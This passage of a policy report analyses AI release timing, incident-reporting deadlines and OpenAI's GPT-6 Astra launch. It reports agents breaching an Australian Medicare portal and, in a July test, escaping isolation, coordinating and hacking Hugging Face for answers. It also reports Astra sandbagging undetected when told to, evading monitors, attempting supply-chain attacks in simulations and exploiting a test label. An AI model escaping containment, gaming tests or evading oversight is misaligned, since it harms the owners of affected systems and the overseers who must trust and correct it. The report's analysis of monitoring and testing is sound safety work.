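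The government would then match its response to the rating. From mildest to strongest, the responses are fixing the single jailbreak, changing the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to verified users, and ending public access. Officials could also protect likely targets, for example by helping hospitals fix their software. The Commerce Department began with the strongest response, ending public access. Limiting access to verified users might have kept Fable available to many of its users, but only if Anthropic had already built a way to verify them.

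The plan doesn't say which rating would justify which response, or how quickly officials would have to assign a rating. A two-week assessment would be too slow for a dangerous jailbreak, and also for a harmless one if the model had to stay offline in the meantime. CNAS acknowledges that its process would only inform the government's decisions, so officials could still overreact. But they would be contradicting a written assessment that other officials and Congress could ask to see.

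Anthropic has since voluntarily promised to notify the government when it identifies a significant jailbreak and to share the new safeguards for testing, but this promise covers only one company.

### Reporting deadlines and the Medicare breach

The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
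|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

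An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal shows how long a warning can take without such a rule. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), the breach occurred on 18 June, and OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare payments, 84 days later, on 10 September. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, but June is better supported because Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, also gives June, and EconoTimes describes the gap as nearly three months.

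The damage seems to have been small. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending. The agent reached non-public files, but OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that nobody believed it had obtained personal information "at this stage". But neither OpenAI nor the government could be sure of that in June, and Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems might also have been affected. For 84 days Services Australia had no warning from OpenAI that would have led it to close the hole the agent had used, and a criminal could have found the same hole. An agency that deleted its access logs after 60 days would have had no logs of the intrusion left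 to examine by then.

If OpenAI had noticed the breach on the day it happened, a five-day deadline would have expired on 23 June and a 15-day deadline on 3 July. But both deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that monitors its agents badly gets more time. A rule that also required adequate monitoring would remove that advantage.

Neither rule probably covered this breach. SB 53 mostly defines critical safety incidents by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in to a statistics portal caused none of these. The EU's rules apply to models on the European market, while EconoTimes describes the agent as a research model. Even if the rules had applied, the developer would have reported to the EU's AI Office or California's Office of Emergency Services. Neither rule sets a deadline for telling the victim, who is often best placed to limit the damage.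 A developer can close this gap itself by recording in its risk register who must warn the owner of any system its agent enters, and within how many hours.

Some of the delay was on the Australian side. Albanese told the public on 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI's notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts that show delays in Canberra. A deadline for developers would not have shortened those two weeks.

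## How long to test before releasing

A developer that can find and fix faults quickly after release has less reason to delay the release to look for them. But some harms happen too fast or are too large to repair, and the chance of preventing them may justify a delay. The developer then has to decide how many weeks of testing are justified.

### When a delay pays

A delay costs whatever good the model would have done in the meantime. It pays if:

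(probability of severe harm now – probability after the delay) × loss > weekly benefit × weeks of delay

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would bring £10 million of benefits a week and that a disaster would cost £30 billion. The company expects four more weeks of testing and repairs to cut the probability of the disaster from 0.6% to 0.4%:

Value of the delay: (0.6% – 0.4%) × £30bn = £60m

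Cost of the delay: 4 × £10m = £40m

The company should wait. But if the four weeks would cut the probability by only 0.1 percentage points, the delay would be worth £30 million, and the company should release the model now.

Nobody can measure the difference between a 0.6% and a 0.4% chance of disaster, so it is more practical to calculate how much the risk must fall to justify a delay. If a four-week delay costs £40 million and a disaster would cost £30 billion, the risk must fall by 0.13 percentage points (£40 million divided by £30 billion). The company can then ask whether its planned work could plausibly reduce the risk that much. If the disaster would cost only £3 billion, the reduction would have to be 1.3 points, which is more than the whole risk, so the delay would cost more than it could save. If the disaster would cost £300 billion, a reduction of 0.013 points would be enough.

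The company should also do the sum for each week separately, because testers usually find the easiest faults first.

| Week | Risk at the end of the week | Value of that week's cut | Total value minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53% | £21m | £11m |
| 2 | 0.47% | £18m | £19m |
| 3 | 0.43% | £12m | £21m |
| 4 | 0.40% | £9m | £20m |

Four weeks are better than none, but three are better still, since the fourth week costs £10 million and is worth £9 million.

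Testing doesn't lower the risk unless somebody acts on the results. A company that would release the model whatever the tests showed gains nothing by running them for longer.

The calculation also depends on whose losses count. If the company expected to pay for a tenth of the damage, it would value the four-week delay at £6 million instead of £60 million. It would then release the model immediately, even though society would be better off if it waited. If customers can switch to a rival's model that is nearly as good, they lose little by waiting, but the company loses their business. Delay can also cause harm if the model would have helped people defend themselves.

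### Releasing early in order to learn

Some developers argue that releasing a model early is the best way to make it safe. OpenAI has long defended a version of this argument, which it calls iterative deployment. The argument depends on the assumptions that real use reveals faults that tests miss and that the company can repair them faster than they do harm. If both are true, an early release does little damage and teaches the company a lot.

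Use after release probably reveals more faults than testing does. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations. A team that tests the model in 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. After release, at a million conversations a day, it would appear about ten times a day. Users also try things that testers would not think of.

A company learns nothing from a fault that appears ten times a day if nobody recognises it, and criminals who find one have good reason to keep quiet. Sometimes the company already has the warning it needs before release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the flattering GPT-4o update felt slightly off, but the company released it in April 2025 because its formal tests and small trials with users looked good. OpenAI learned from the release, but it could have learned much of the same thing by taking its testers more seriously.

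Whether a fault can be undone depends on the harm as well as the model. A company can restore an earlier version of a chatbot within days, but it can't take back published weights, stolen data or instructions for a weapon.

The assumption about speed is weakest for cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of GPT-6 Astra, attack a simulated company network with its safeguards off. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A developer that takes a day to respond would be too late to prevent such an attack.

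The argument for early release therefore works for faults that are common, mild and easy to notice, such as clumsy answers or refusals of harmless requests. It is weaker for rare and irreversible harms, because the first case the company learns from could be a disaster.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer makes a model available gradually and uses what it learns at each stage to decide whether to continue. OpenAI made the idea prominent with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, so at first it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied misuse and ways to detect machine-written text.

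OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This doesn't show whether the delay worked, because there would also have been little misuse if the model had never been very dangerous. OpenAI also couldn't stop others from releasing similar models during the delay. In August, two recent computer science graduates published their own model, the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding.

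OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, each a different version of the model that it could not withdraw once published. Developers now more often keep one model on their own servers and give successive groups of people access to it, which lets them go back a stage. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would initially get GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Use by a company's own staff can also be a stage. According to OpenAI's technical report on the model's safety, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a version had to pass a new test of the model's behaviour before internal use. Its use was then restricted for a period before most staff could have it as a coding agent.

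A small first stage limits the damage but takes longer to reveal faults. If the company in the earlier example opened its model to 1% of users, the fault would appear about once every ten days instead of ten times a day. The company would need to wait 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Over those 30 days, the fault would appear about three times on average, compared with 300 times in a full release.

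This calculation assumes that the first users resemble the later ones, and they often don't. Vetted security teams will find out whether a model is useful to defenders, but they are unlikely to include a fraudster. A developer can partly make up for this by paying people to attack the model during the first stage.

### Days or months of testing

Little public data exists on how long developers test their models. The best-known figures come from the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), which reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its newest models, compared with several months in the past. Some people testing o3, a model due for release that month, had less than a week. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one said that some dangerous abilities came to light only after two months. Former staff also complained that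 OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released.

OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that the versions it tested were almost the same as those it released. It said it was confident in its methods and had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. METR, one of the outside groups, had about three weeks to test an early version of o3 and warned that this was relatively short.

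The number of weeks spent testing is a poor measure of how much testing was done. A hundred testers with full access can do more in a week than two can in six months. Automated tests can also run in parallel. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra took 200,000 hours of computing on a standard type of chip, which would take one chip almost 23 years but 300 chips about four weeks. The company also used automated tests to check that old jailbreaks still failed and to try systematic variations on them.

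These automated searches found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then blocked, while hired attackers from four private firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But the automated attackers could see Astra's reasoning and the rules its safeguards followed. The firms had less information, though more than an ordinary user would, so the results don't prove that machines are better attackers.

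Other parts of testing are hard to speed up. In one trial, OpenAI told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser without human help. Astra took 29 hours to succeed against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours against the official version. If OpenAI had stopped the test after a day, it would have recorded a failure. AISI has likewise found that letting AI agents use more computing power changes how capable they appear.

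Studies with people take even longer. Astra scored above OpenAI's warning levels on three of the company's four tests of whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI applied the stronger safeguards without waiting for laboratory trials with volunteers, which might have shown that the danger was smaller. This is a sensible way to save time when the precaution has few drawbacks, but it doesn't help a developer that wants to show that a model is safe enough to need fewer safeguards.

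People also have to check that the automated tests measure what they should. In one biology test, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many there were. Some early versions of Astra inferred from a label in the test's software that there was only one. OpenAI discovered this in records of the models' work and has since retired the test. A developer that had automated everything and looked only at the scores would probably have missed it.

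### How a race shortens testing

A company that knows it should test for longer may still release early because it expects a rival to do so. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically, using teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team in the model has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is between 0 and 1 and measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

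Suppose nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. For n teams, the level of safety at which no team could do better by changing its choice alone is:

s = μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Number of teams | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely. A lower μ does too, because when teams' abilities are similar, a team can gain more by cutting safety.

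The most surprising result is that disaster can become more likely when every team knows every other team's ability. The leader's level of safety is then its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e. With two teams and both e and μ equal to 1, the average lead is one third, so the average level of safety is also one third, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Teams that don't know where they stand are more cautious, because they might be giving up safety unnecessarily.

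In practice, a company can test for as long as its lead over rivals lasts, whether that is two months or three days. The result also suggests a drawback to publishing test scores, since rivals learn from them how far behind they are. But outsiders need those scores to check a company's decisions, and rivals could still guess if the scores were secret.

The model fits today's releases only partly. In the model, teams race once and only the first to finish wins, whereas a company that releases a chatbot second can still sell it and try again a few months later. Safety in the model only lowers a team's chance of winning, but real customers may avoid a company whose agents break into other people's systems. These differences make the real race less dangerous than the one in the model. However, every team in the model bears the full harm of a disaster, while real companies can leave much of the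 damage to others, which gives them less reason to be careful.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

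The clause has a reasonable purpose, because safeguards that criminals can avoid by switching to another company's model may burden honest users more than they reduce harm. Having to acknowledge publicly that it is using the clause should also discourage OpenAI from using it casually. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and it could lower its standards while still keeping its promise to be safer than a careless rival. If other companies adopted the same clause, one bad release could lead all of them to lower their requirements. A better version would require an outside body to confirm that the risks had changed, and would set minimum requirements that applied regardless of what rivals released.

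OpenAI's announcements about Astra in August and September did not invoke the clause. The company slowed the model's release instead. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this might be the first time a leading developer had done so with its own model over cyber risks. Competition, then, doesn't always prevent a slowdown. Still, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that the leading companies had settled on the milder word "pacing". The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* questioned whether the slowdown would survive commercial pressure with no regulator in charge.

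### GPT-6 Astra's four weeks

OpenAI warned on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached its highest capability threshold for cybersecurity, and released the model 27 days later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | After its models break into Hugging Face, OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out the Critical level for Astra and pauses internal work that falls short of stricter security rules |
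| 18 August | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause and says its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | The large training run restarts |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is at the Critical level and that its safeguards are sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

The pauses didn't all give testers more time with Astra. The two-week pause followed the July break-in, in which Astra played no part, and OpenAI hasn't said exactly when the pause began. The large training run was for future versions of the model. OpenAI put new safety and security requirements in place, then restarted the run four days before concluding that Astra was at the Critical level.

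OpenAI used the four weeks to measure Astra's capabilities and strengthen the safeguards around it. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but some of those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed too recently to be in that data, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

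The company also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time. The real chance should be lower, because the test left out the filters and account checks that an attacker would also have to get past. The prompts were also unusually hard, since OpenAI had designed them to defeat its earlier models.

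A separate monitoring system now looks for signs that Astra is going beyond what its user asked, and can pause or end the task. OpenAI estimated in August that similar monitoring of its internal work took about 20% as much computing as the work itself. OpenAI also acknowledges that the monitor may miss some harmful actions, or catch them too late.

The main uncertainty at release was whether people could still tell what Astra was doing. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test and hide it, the monitors usually missed it. If a model tried this on its own, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The company had not seen Astra do this without being told to.

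This matters more in areas where OpenAI relied on low scores than in cybersecurity, where Astra had already reached the highest level. Astra stayed below the Critical level in biology and below the High level in AI self-improvement, but such results could be meaningless if a model can hide its abilities.

AISI tested Astra before release and found that it had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. AISI did not have time to complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it did not know how much those abilities would matter in practice. OpenAI released the model anyway and described these limitations in its report the same day.

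### Findings after release

OpenAI reported before release that Astra was its best-behaved model so far. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. On 9 September, six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to its report that a model that passes such tests may still be unreliable in other settings.

AISI published a less favourable result on 28 September. In its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Gooding also contrasts OpenAI's praise for the model's conduct with independent tests in which it went beyond its instructions, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both sets of results may be correct, because a model can learn to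 avoid one kind of forbidden shortcut and still take another. The difference is a good reason to have outsiders design some of the tests.

The evidence on Astra's abilities also became stronger. Before release, the security firm Irregular had found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but never broke into a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows the largest gain on the easy challenges, from 14% to 63%, while neither model solved any of the hardest ones. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, which Sol had never done. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the target as a business network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in.

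The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one in some ways. According to Thesis9, it had no security team watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show that a member of the public could use Astra to do the same. But much depends on those safeguards, because someone who got past all of them would have a very capable attacker.

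### Whether four weeks was enough

The lack of a disaster since September would be almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's delay reduced the risk. If the delay had cut the risk from 0.6% to 0.4%, the chance of avoiding disaster would have risen only from 99.4% to 99.6%. A developer therefore needs evidence that it can gather more quickly.

The most useful figure to publish would be a weekly count of serious new faults found before release. Suppose testers found 12 in the first week, then seven, three and one. They would probably find very little in a fifth week. If they instead found five, six, five and six, they were still finding faults at about the same rate when the company released the model, and it should have waited. The count would mean little if the testers had changed their methods or worked fewer hours, so the company would also have to publish their methods and hours. OpenAI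 has not published such a count for Astra.

When outsiders discover a fault after release, the developer can also ask whether another week or two of testing would have revealed it, and whether knowing about it would have changed the release decision. AISI's September simulations are the best candidate so far for something longer testing would have revealed. They tested how Astra behaves when it works independently, which is close to the subject AISI had to leave unfinished. But they used a new evaluation, so AISI might not have been able to run them in August even with more time.

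Records from the monitoring system could also help, if OpenAI published how often the system stopped Astra from doing something dangerous and how often it acted too late. Many successful stops could mean either a good monitor or a badly behaved model. Late stops would be clearer evidence that the model had needed more work.

On the public evidence, four weeks was enough for OpenAI to confirm the danger and substantially improve its safeguards, but not for AISI to finish its tests. If OpenAI had delayed the release, waiting for those tests would have been better than adding an arbitrary number of weeks, because it would have known what it was waiting for.

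The argument against waiting is that the test results might not have led to a fix. Making a model's reasoning easier to monitor could take months of research, and a short delay that changes nothing has no value in the formula. But if the results were bad, OpenAI could still have restricted Astra's work as an agent at first, much as it had already limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

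### The risk from a model that stays inside

The break-even formula assumes that a model does no harm while the company holds it back. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the main cause was a research model that the company never intended to release.

OpenAI was testing how well the model could hack. It had reduced the model's safeguards to see what the model could do, and had tried to isolate it from the internet. Many copies of the model worked as separate agents, and some had tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Instead of giving up, some agents exploited previously unknown flaws to reach the internet, shared what they found with other agents, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers.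 Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

OpenAI had a warning well before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this was. They closed the routes they knew about, rebuilt the affected system and resumed the tests. The agents had found another way out by 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild. They got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

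Longer testing before release would not have prevented this break-in, and could have made it more likely, because it happened during a test.

Suppose the tests run during the four-week delay in the first example had a 0.1% chance of causing the £30 billion disaster. The expected loss of £30 million would reduce the value of the delay from £60 million to £30 million, less than its £40 million cost. The company still should not release the model without the tests, because it can make them safer. If better safeguards cut the chance of disaster by a factor of 100, the expected loss would fall to £300,000 and the delay would again be worth more than it costs.

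A reduction of that size may be possible in some cases. OpenAI found afterwards that running a model with the instructions and software from its public product could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it in this kind of test. But those instructions may also make the model try less hard, so testers remove them to measure the most it can do. For such tests, the developer has to rely on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning did not run on the July tests. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

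OpenAI now monitors all training and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A developer that holds a model back from release needs rules like these from the first day of training.
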